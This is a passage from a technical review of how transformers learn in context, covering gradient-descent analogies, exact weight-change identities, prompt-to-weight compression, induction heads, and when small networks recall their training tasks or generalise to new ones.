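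Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that in fine-tuning, the gradient for one layer depends on all the layers after it, whereas a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it. They designed a variant of gradient descent that respects this limit by training each layer on its own guess at the next token. Over all six datasets, the variant raised the similarity to in-context learning from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and they could not rule out that the variant's much larger gradients caused the improvement.

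In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. They prompted the model with one to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets, and separately fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at several learning rates. In some runs they trained all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of a single layer, in case in-context learning corresponds to training a small part of the model.

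Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients, so the order of the demonstrations cannot matter. To test whether the same is true of in-context learning, Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations from a news-topic dataset in ten different orders and measured how much the next-token probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more with in-context learning than with gradient descent, even when gradient descent used small batches, which make it depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

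Deutch and colleagues reply that the order argument works only against whole-batch gradient descent, while Dai and colleagues trained on one demonstration at a time. The small-batch runs partly address this objection. But sensitivity to order faded as fine-tuning went on, and Shen and colleagues measured it only every 20 passes. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, so these runs do not quite test their procedure.

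The other test compared the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted model's top ten overlapped less with the fine-tuned model's top ten than with its own when the prompt was reordered. But most pairs of fine-tuned models, trained with different learning rates and saved at different stages of training, also had little overlap. Low overlap therefore does not rule out that in-context learning resembles a form of gradient descent that nobody tested.

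The difference in accuracy is harder to explain away. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations mostly did worse than putting them in the prompt, and it took hundreds of examples to reach comparable accuracy:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (whether one sentence follows from another) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
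| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model identifies a task it learned in pretraining, so it needs less information from the demonstrations than gradient descent does.

This evidence counts against the idea that a prompt imitates fine-tuning of the language model, but much less against the regression results, in which the forward pass adjusts a small rule using that rule's own simple gradient. Deutch and colleagues reasonably object that researchers use "gradient descent" to describe both processes.

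### An exact change for one token

The matrix $\Delta W$ of Dai and colleagues is the same for every query, but it exists only if attention has no softmax. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) keeps the softmax and applies the change to the MLP's weights instead. This version is exact but requires a different matrix for every query.

Let $A(x)$ be the vector that enters the MLP at the query's position when the query $x$ stands alone, and $A(C,x)$ the vector when a context $C$ comes before it. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$. To remove the context without changing what the MLP computes, we need a change $\Delta W$ with

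$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta W\, A(x) = W\,\delta A,$$

where $\delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$ is the effect of the context on the vector. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

The matrix $(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{\top}/\|A(x)\|^2$ maps $A(x)$ to $W\,\delta A$, because $A(x)^{\top}A(x) = \|A(x)\|^2$ cancels the denominator. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\|W\,\delta A\|/\|A(x)\|$, the smallest possible for a matrix that does this. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and all its outputs lie along a single direction. It maps vectors perpendicular to $A(x)$ to zero.

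As a check, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $A(x) = (1,0)$ and $A(C,x) = (1,1)$. Then $\delta A = (0,1)$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The changed matrix turns the vector without context into the vector with context, as it should.

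Now suppose another query has $A(x) = (2,0)$ and the context again adds $(0,1)$. The right result is $(2,1)$, but the matrix from the first query gives $(2,2)$. To get $(2,1)$, the lower left entry of the change must be 0.5 instead of 1. In general, a weight change that reproduces the context's effect on one query doesn't reproduce its effect on another.

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries $A(C,x)$ around the MLP, so Dherin and colleagues need a second correction, which adds $\delta A$ to the bias at the end of the MLP. They compare this vector to task vectors, which are activation vectors that can make a model perform a task without demonstrations.

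### Is it gradient descent?

The derivation uses only two vectors and a matrix, and assumes only that $A(x)$ is not zero. Dherin and colleagues state that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those at initialisation, so it applies to gibberish as well as to demonstrations. It also holds for any layer that can take in a context, not only attention. The identity therefore cannot explain why some prompts help and others do not.

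They go further and describe the effect of the context as a learning process. Add the context tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ one at a time, and let $W_i$ be the changed matrix after $i$ tokens. Each new token adds some matrix $G_i$, so $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$. This is a gradient descent step with learning rate $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac1h \operatorname{tr}(G_i^{\top} W),$$

whose gradient is $-G_i/h$. But one can do this with any sequence. The numbers 5, 3, 8 are gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $2w$, which lowers $w$ by 2, and then on the loss $-5w$, which raises it by 5. The losses are chosen to fit the steps, and so they explain nothing about them.

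Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding updates. Their reply is that the interest lies in the structure of the update,

$$G_i = \frac{W_0\,\big[A_{i+1} - A_i\big]\,A_0^{\top}}{\|A_0\|^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the attention output for the query after $i$ context tokens (so $A_0$ is $A(x)$) and $W_0$ is the MLP matrix before any change. The bracket measures how much one more token alters the attention output, so a token that alters nothing contributes nothing. This could be a useful way to measure a token's influence. Still, influence is not the same as reducing an error on the task.

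They also give a case in which the update does reduce an error. Suppose the context consists of regression examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query enters as $(x, 0)$. Linear attention with suitable weights produces

$$A(C,x) = (x, 0) - \eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\,(x_i, y_i).$$

Replace the MLP by a single linear layer that applies a starting rule $w_0$ to the first part of this vector and subtracts the second. Its output is

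$$w_0 \cdot x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)(x_i \cdot x),$$

which is the prediction after one gradient step on the squared error, starting from $w_0$. With the earlier demonstrations $(1,0) \to 1$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, the query $(0,1)$, $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 1/3$, it comes to 1, as it did for the hand-built attention layer. So the implicit change of weights can be a true least-squares step. However, this depends on weights that Dherin and colleagues chose for the purpose, so it shows what a transformer is able to do and not what a language model does.

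Their experiment with trained weights used a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, trained on regression prompts with two-dimensional inputs. They calculated the implicit change to the MLP matrix after each demonstration and, separately, fine-tuned that matrix on the same demonstrations one at a time. The error on the query fell in much the same way in both cases, and the two changes to the matrix pointed in similar directions.

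This is better evidence than the identity, because the algebra does not guarantee that the implicit change will align with a real gradient. But it comes from a tiny model trained only for this task. The paper also does not report the same comparison for an untrained network, the control that undermined much of the evidence from Dai and colleagues.

In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the examples one by one. With attention, the change that each further example made to the implicit weights shrank towards zero, but with the recurrent network it stayed erratic. They offer this as a reason why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. The identity holds for both networks, so the difference must come from what the attention or recurrent layer computes.

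### Every layer of a modern language model

The simplest form of the identity covers one block and the last token. Dherin and colleagues extended it to stacks of blocks, and in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression the outputs with and without the context agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position and to blocks that normalise their vectors before attention and before the MLP, as is standard in practice. If $f$ is the full input to the MLP without context and $g$ the full input with it, the change is

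$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(g - f)\,f^{\top}}{\|f\|^2}.$$

This form shows how little the result assumes, since it would hold even if $g$ came from a random number generator. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula using a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, not a language model.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Many recent language models have no bias to hold the second correction, and their MLPs begin with two matrices instead of one. For Google's Gemma models, the researchers make a rank-one change to each matrix and put the remaining correction into a scaling vector at the end of the MLP. They prove that an exact change exists whenever some weights can compensate for the altered input to the MLP and others can produce any required shift in its output. Llama, Mistral,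 Qwen and most other common designs meet this condition. A block that ends by normalising its output with a fixed scale would not, but the researchers know of no real model built that way.

The procedure first runs the model with the context and records the output of every layer. It then runs the model without the context and changes the weights layer by layer until each output matches the record. In one test, the prompt to Gemma 3 1B was a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model, which never received the prompt, produced the same token as the original at every step. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice, agreement was 87.5%. The scaling correction divides by numbers that can be close to zero, and a version that mostly avoids this raised agreement to 100%. The method also worked on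 a prompt containing an image, with Gemma 3 4B, and on Falcon-7B.

The agreement confirms that the algebra holds in a real model despite rounding errors. Because the theorem guarantees this agreement, it is not evidence about how the model learns. The procedure also calculates new weights for every token, which requires running the model with the context, the very run the procedure is meant to replace. Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence does not imply that the transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

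Infinitely many weight changes give the same output, so the change does not show where a model stores the demonstrated task. In principle, a change to the last layer alone could replace the whole context, but in practice this caused numerical problems. Goldwaser and colleagues spread the change over all the layers to keep it small.

### Compressing a prompt into fixed weights

A single change that worked for all queries would be more useful, because a user could install a prompt once and then leave it out. Dherin and colleagues used least squares to find the matrix that best approximates the exact changes for a set of sample queries. For the two queries in the hand example, which need 1 and 0.5 in the lower left corner, the least-squares value is 0.6. It gives $(1, 0.6)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and $(2, 1.2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. In a one-layer regression transformer, they fitted the matrix to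 between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. When fitted to only a few queries, the matrix worked well on those but badly on new ones. This gap narrowed as they fitted it to more queries.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the idea to Gemma 3 1B. They run the model on sample inputs with and without an instruction and compare the attention outputs in each layer. The average difference $\delta_i$ becomes a fixed vector. If $a_i$ is the attention output for sample $i$ without the instruction, the fixed matrix is

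$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is ordinary linear regression. Mazzawi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights and approach the solution in small steps over batches of samples. So the patch comes from training the model without the instruction to imitate the model with the instruction.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction in the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed patch |
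|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a word in a made-up dictionary of 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| The same with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten samples were enough for the arithmetic. The patch also worked for rewriting toxic comments politely, lowering measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as with the instruction (6.7%). However, its rewrites were less similar to the reference rewrites, scoring 62 on a standard similarity measure, compared with 68 for the instruction.

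The patch performed comparably to prompting on translation but lost two fifths of the accuracy on capitals, though Mazzawi and colleagues describe both results as highly comparable to prompting. The dictionary results matter more for the theory, because the model cannot have known the made-up entries from pretraining. A fixed change of weights can evidently hold at least small amounts of new information from a prompt. But accuracy dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from the samples used to fit the patch. With the dictionary in the prompt, attention can look up the entry for each question, whereas the patch reproduces only an average of what attention did on the samples.

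The conversion also works in the other direction. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaces a change of weights with vectors added to the activations at every position, which the paper calls steering prompts. The accuracy was nearly identical.

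## When a small transformer recalls its training tasks and when it learns new ones

An identity that holds for any weights cannot show which computation training produces. In small transformers trained on artificial data, researchers can trace the computation from one component to the next. Because they choose the training tasks, they can also tell whether a network recalls one of those tasks (often called *task recognition*) or works out a new rule from the prompt (often called *task learning*).

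### Matching and copying

The best-understood circuit for learning from a prompt is the *induction head*. Suppose the prompt is A B A C A B A and the network has to predict the next symbol. A crude method is to count all the symbols, which gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. A better method is to count only the symbols that followed the earlier A's. These were B, C and B, so B gets 2/3 and C gets 1/3.

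A single attention head cannot easily do this, because it would have to find positions that come just after an A, and the vector at each position initially contains only that position's own symbol. Two heads in successive layers can do it together. At every position, the first head attends to the previous position and copies its symbol into a separate part of the residual stream. The second head computes its query from the current symbol and its keys from these stored previous symbols, so it attends to the positions whose previous symbol was A and copies the symbols at those positions.

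| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Previous symbol, stored by the first head | – | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Matches the final A | | yes | | yes | | yes | |

The match does not have to be all or nothing. If matching positions get an attention score of $\beta$ and the others get 0, the softmax gives these predictions:

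| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.661 | 0.330 |

With $\beta = 0$ the head attends to everything equally and merely counts symbols. As $\beta$ grows, its predictions approach those from counting pairs.

Elhage and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on ordinary text and found induction heads in them. They tested the models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, the heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. These sequences could not have appeared in the training data, so the heads were applying a general rule rather than completing memorized phrases.

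In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether induction heads also explain in-context learning in larger language models, up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, in the same short period that induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token.

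The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is weaker for larger models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads at test time removed most of the in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered it clear that the heads contribute, but less clear that they account for most of the effect. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and in-context learning appear at the same time during training, which may be due to a common cause. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in a large model that match text with similar meaning, such as a sentence and its translation, which makes a wider role plausible. However, they measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a long text, which is different from testing whether a model can follow a few demonstrations.

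### Recall or regression

An induction head works on any sequence, including kinds absent from the network's training data. A network could instead store its training tasks and use the prompt only to identify which one applies. In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues investigated when transformers do this, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used the regression problem described earlier, with eight-dimensional inputs and 16 noisy demonstrations per prompt. Before training, they drew a fixed list of weight vectors, and they took each training prompt's vector from this list instead of drawing a new one. The length of the list is the *task diversity*.

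They compared the trained networks with two ideal predictors. One knows the list $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and averages over it by Bayes' rule:

$$\hat w_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_k = \sum_i (y_i - w_k\cdot x_i)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, which is Bayes' rule for a prior that covers all possible weight vectors.

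In a one-dimensional example, suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 2. After one demonstration with input 1 and output 2, the recall predictor puts practically all its weight on slope 1, the nearer of the two. Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 estimates the slope as 2/1.25 = 1.6. After four such demonstrations, the ridge estimate rises to 1.88, while the recall predictor's estimate stays at 1 however many more demonstrations are added.

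With short lists, the transformers behaved like the recall predictor and failed on new weight vectors. With long lists they behaved like ridge regression and handled new vectors about as well as familiar ones. The change came at between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 vectors. (Garg and colleagues had used 32 million, far above this range.)

This result is hard to explain with any theory that assumes a perfectly fitted model. The recall predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a network that generalises has not reached the minimum of its training loss. Raventós and colleagues called its behaviour non-Bayesian for this reason. The result also offers a way around the problem of tasks with zero prior probability, since training on enough different tasks can produce a method that works for tasks outside the training list.

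Researchers disagreed about why there is a threshold. One possible explanation is that a network generalises when it runs out of room to store tasks. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, contrast this with an explanation based on how fast a small transformer learns the memorising and generalising solutions.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

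The most detailed study of the question so far is *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, *Physical Review X*, November 2026). Its tasks are Markov chains over ten symbols, which are like the hidden Markov models described earlier except that each symbol is itself the state. Before training, Gibson, Cui and Reddy drew $K$ tables of transition probabilities at random, one for each chain. Each training sequence was a fresh run of up to 256 symbols from one of the $K$ chains, and the network had to predict every next symbol.

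The setting comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, who argued that in-context learning is best seen as a mixture of algorithms. They found that a transformer in this setting moves between four methods of prediction:

| Method | What it takes from the sequence | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | How common each symbol is | The same frequencies |
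| Count pairs | Which symbols have followed the current one | The same frequencies |
| Recall from symbols | Symbol frequencies, to identify the training chain | That chain's stored probabilities |
| Recall from pairs | Pair frequencies, to identify the training chain | That chain's stored probabilities |

All four are versions of Bayes' rule, with different priors and different evidence. Counting pairs, for example, corresponds to a prior in which every transition table is equally likely. If $m$ of the $n$ earlier occurrences of the current symbol led to a given next symbol, the prediction for it is

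$$\frac{m+1}{n+10}.$$

With an alphabet of three symbols, the 10 would be a 3, and the symbol after A B A C A B A would be B with probability 3/6, C with probability 2/6 and A with probability 1/6.

Recall needs much less evidence than counting. Picking out one of 128 chains takes only 7 bits of information, whereas a new table has 90 free probabilities to estimate. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 training chains, recall from pairs nears its best performance after about 100 symbols and recall from symbols after about 1,000. Counting pairs takes around 10,000 symbols to catch up. But recall works only on the training chains, and the network has to store all their tables in its weights.

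The network was a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. It began by counting symbols, whatever the number of chains. With few chains, it then moved to recall from symbols and gradually to recall from pairs, and it never did well on new chains. With more than about 94 chains, the loss suddenly dropped to the level of counting pairs, and the network could predict chains that were not in its training data. With intermediate numbers of chains, the network gained this ability but later lost it and relied on recall. The same four phases appeared in variants of the network and the data, except that a network with one layer never used pairs.

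### Tracing the two circuits

To find out how the network carries out each method, Gibson and colleagues treated each component's input as a sum of contributions from earlier components, and drew the network as a graph with each contribution as an edge. The graph had 23 edges because they treated the inputs to an attention head's queries and keys separately.

They ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded what passed along each edge. They replaced the contribution of one edge at a time with its average over the sequences and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. If this barely changed the predictions, the edge was presumably unimportant. They kept the edges whose divergence was above a cut-off, removed all the others at once, and checked how well the remaining circuit predicted. After they added or removed an edge or two in three of the four circuits, the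 circuits retained much of the full network's performance.

In the phase that counts pairs, they found an induction head. (Much of its information passed through the first MLP, which an induction head doesn't strictly need.) The circuit that recalls from pairs also starts with a head that copies the previous symbol, but the rest of it works differently:

1. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
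2. The second attention head attends almost evenly to the whole sequence, and so averages these vectors.
3. The second MLP combines the average with the current symbol and outputs the stored probabilities for what comes next.

In a formula,

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, since it tells the second MLP which chain is in play.

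The first MLP is necessary because averaging loses information about pairs of symbols unless a nonlinear function is applied to each pair first. Suppose one chain always switches between A and B, and another chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Both produce A half the time. If $\lambda$ is a sum of one vector for the earlier symbol and one for the later symbol, its average depends only on how common the symbols are, so it is the same for both chains. If $\lambda$ is instead 1 for a repeated symbol and 0 for a change, its average is 0 for the switching chain and 0.5 for the coin. An attention head can't compute this function by itself, because it copies the two symbols separately and adds them.

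The strongest evidence for this reading of the circuit comes from an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another. The network then continued from the second sequence's current symbol, but with the first chain's transition probabilities. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors and found that, when the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the vectors represented which training chain was likely rather than the pair frequencies.

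### How training finds the induction head

Neither part of an induction head is useful without the other. An earlier head stores previous symbols, which does not help unless a later head matches on them, and the later head cannot do so until they are stored. It is therefore not obvious how gradient descent could build both parts in small steps.

Gibson and colleagues studied this in a transformer without MLPs, in the limit of infinitely many chains. Because all ten symbols are interchangeable, they could reduce the network to eight parameters plus the attention it pays to each relative position. Only two numbers mattered for the change to counting pairs. $\delta$ sets how strongly the first head attends to the previous symbol, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second head attends to matches. Both start near zero, where attention is uniform and the network just counts symbols.

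A rough calculation suggests that near this point the loss depends only on the product $\beta\delta$. The network would then have no reason to leave, and could as easily drift towards two negative values as two positive ones. A more careful calculation gives

$$\text{loss} \approx \text{loss of counting symbols} - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta,$$

with both constants positive, so each parameter starts to grow on its own.

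Both constants come mostly from weak correlations in the data, not from counting pairs. The constant $c_\delta$ is positive because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier. With ten symbols, the average probability is 10.8% instead of 10%. Attending to the previous symbol therefore helps a little even without a second head, because that symbol is a slightly better guess than average for the next one. The constant $c_\beta$ is positive because of a similarly weak correlation between the current symbol and the symbols that came before its usual successors. These small advantages move the network slowly towards the induction head. When both parameters are large enough for the softmax to become selective, the loss falls sharply, which is why the circuit seems to appear suddenly.

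To test this, the researchers redrew the second-to-last symbol of every sequence at random, which removes the two-step correlation. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts that, if the network trains only on the last symbol of each sequence, the time to form the circuit grows as $N/\ln N$ with the sequence length $N$. Sequences of 1,024 symbols should therefore take a little over three times as many steps as sequences of 256. This scaling held in the stripped-down model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP, but it did not fully carry over to the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings used in practice. The calculation is also an approximation near the starting point, so it does not prove that training a full transformer must end in an induction head.

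### The first threshold

The full network took about the same number of training steps to form an induction head regardless of the number of chains, but it took longer to learn to recall when there were more chains to tell apart. Gibson and colleagues therefore explain the threshold at 94 chains as the point beyond which the induction head forms before the network learns to recall.

Being first matters because the circuits share the job of prediction. Suppose the network gives the correct next symbol a probability of

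$$p = \theta\, p_{\text{recall}} + (1-\theta)\, p_{\text{pairs}},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight on the recall circuit. Training raises $\theta$ whenever $p_{\text{recall}}$ is the larger of the two. It also improves each circuit in proportion to that circuit's weight. If recall is slightly better early on and $\theta$ climbs to 0.9, the pair-counting circuit receives only a ninth as strong a training signal as the recall circuit. It may then never develop, even if it would have been the better of the two in the end.

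This explanation fits the behaviour of networks trained near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early and the others still had not after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

They also directly changed how fast the network learns each method. In one experiment, they cut the gradient on the first head's attention to the previous symbol to a tenth, which slows the formation of the induction head but leaves the network's predictions at any given weights unchanged. This roughly doubled the threshold. In another, they gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain, so that the network could learn to recall without first learning to recognise chains. This raised the threshold about tenfold. Slowing the gradient is the cleaner test, because supplying the identity makes recall easier to compute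 as well as faster to learn. Both results show that the threshold of 94 depends on the details of training, not only on the data.

### The second threshold

Above 94 chains, the network generalises first, but recall from pairs still has a lower loss on the training chains. Training continues to reduce the loss, so the recall circuit slowly develops and eventually takes over, and the network loses its ability to predict new chains. This is a form of overfitting. Testing the network halfway through training and again at the end would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it can learn new tasks.

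With enough chains, this should never happen, because the network cannot store them all. Gibson and colleagues put this second threshold at about 7,000 chains in their preprint. They measured how long it took after the induction head appeared for the training loss to fall below that of counting pairs, which is possible only with some recall. This interval grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^2}, \qquad K_2 \approx 7{,}000,$$

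so it becomes infinite at $K_2$. A separate estimate came from the share of chains that a network had memorised by the end of training. This share fell steadily above about 256 chains, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at around 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations. A network that will never recall looks just like one that needs more training, so the second threshold is much less certain than the first.

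The step from task vector to prediction seems to limit the storage. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs hardly changed the threshold, but removing a layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector lowered it tenfold. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the number of coordinates in the task vector, up to about 100 coordinates, which is the number of possible pairs.

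With a task vector at least that large and enough training chains, the simplified circuit predicted new chains about as well as counting pairs would, although it contained no induction head. A task vector of that size can hold all the pair frequencies, and the decoder can compute the prediction from them. So a network with a task vector is not necessarily recalling a stored task.

The two thresholds help to settle the earlier dispute. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the thresholds have different causes, and that this is why the change from recall to generalisation looks like a race in some experiments and like a shortage of capacity in others.

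### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also predict whether a transformer will recall its training tasks or generalise, but without looking inside the network. They treat training as Bayesian inference about which of these two methods to use. The evidence for a method is how well it predicts the training data, and more complicated methods have a lower prior probability.

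To measure complexity, they wrote each method as a short computer program, together with any data it needs, and compressed it. The program that recalls must include a table of all the training tasks, so its compressed size $B_M$ grows with task diversity. The size $B_G$ of the general program stays the same. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of recall are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(B_M^{\beta} - B_G^{\beta}\big).$$

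Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower recall's loss is than the other method's on the training tasks. The constant $\alpha$ accounts for networks learning less from each successive step, $\gamma$ sets the overall rate, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the attention score above) sets how heavily complexity counts. The network's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on recall.

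Suppose that $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\Delta L = 0.01$, and that the complexity term is 5.

| Training steps | Evidence for recall | Log odds | Weight on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |

The simpler method dominates at first, and the better-fitting one takes over as evidence builds up. Generalisation is temporary on this account too. If adding tasks doubled the complexity term from 5 to 10, the crossover would move from 250,000 steps to 1,000,000. In practice the delay should be even longer, because the two methods make nearly the same predictions when there are many tasks, which shrinks $\Delta L$.

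Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification problem, and a task where the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. They fitted the three constants to groups of 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and held back a fifth of the combinations of number of tasks and training time for testing. Across 72 such groups, the formula matched the networks' predictions very well. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average.

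Solving the urn task requires only the frequency of each kind of ball, and a one-layer transformer can learn it without any induction head. Generalisation was still temporary, so a full explanation of why it fades cannot depend on how induction heads form or decay.

The formula does not apply to the earliest part of training, when a network follows neither method. It covers predictions on the training tasks only, and its constants must be fitted separately for each setting. In three of the classification settings, it gave recall too little weight when there were few tasks, so the researchers multiplied the general program's size by five. The formula correctly predicted that the time until generalisation fades grows faster than the number of tasks. But in the two longest experiments, with 256 and 512 urns and up to 10 million steps, generalisation faded later than predicted.

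Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In the new experiments, networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both ridge regression and the recall predictor during training, but approached the recall predictor faster. This suggests that they would eventually switch to recall. All the new experiments used at most 4,096 tasks, which is well below the original threshold, although the two studies also used different noise levels and networks.

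### What could separate the two explanations

The explanations overlap a good deal, and the two papers share an author, Gautam Reddy. Wurgaft and colleagues say theirs explains why a network would favour one method, and they leave open how training brings this about. The two explanations still make different predictions in at least two places.

Near the first threshold, the formula depends only on the tasks and the amount of training, so it gives every network trained on 94 chains the same odds of using each method. If those odds were even, each network should blend the two methods, but Gibson and colleagues found that networks used mostly one or the other, depending on the random seed. Slowing the gradient doubled the threshold without changing either method's loss or program size, which also supports the race explanation. One could fit new constants to the slowed networks, but the formula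 would not have predicted the change. A fair test would be to fit the formula to ordinary networks trained on Markov chains, which Wurgaft and colleagues have not done, and then measure its error on slowed ones.

When there are very many tasks, the disagreement is about whether recall is impossible or just very slow. If capacity is the limit, a network trained on 10,000 chains will keep generalising however long it trains. In the formula, recall eventually takes over if its loss is even slightly lower than that of generalising. Training for longer may not settle this, since 512 urns already needed 10 million steps. Changing the size of the network seems more practical, but only a precise result would distinguish the two explanations. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs led to more recall. They describe this as a smaller penalty on complexity, but Gibson and colleagues could equally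 well describe it as more room for storage. An experiment would have to show that networks below some size do not begin to recall at all, and that networks above it begin to recall within a predictable time.

### From Markov chains to text

Gibson and colleagues did not test a language model. They trained their networks on a fixed number of unrelated tasks, all equally common. Ordinary text has no fixed list of tasks. Its tasks overlap, and some are vastly more common than others, so a language model could well recall the common ones and infer the rare ones from the prompt. We therefore can't use the figures of 94 and 7,000 to estimate how much task variety a language model needs. The division of labour between layers more plausibly carries over, with early layers gathering evidence from parts of the prompt, attention pooling it into a task vector, and later layers applying that vector to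 the query. Gibson and colleagues point out that this fits other researchers' findings on how layers specialise in language models.

Some direct evidence suggests that a language model, like these small networks, acquires separate mechanisms at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of vectors. Each sequence was produced by repeatedly applying a fixed, unknown rotation or reflection. They cut several sequences into segments, shuffled the segments together and marked each segment with a label for its sequence. The labels changed from prompt to prompt. When a label reappeared, the network had to continue that sequence from where it had stopped.

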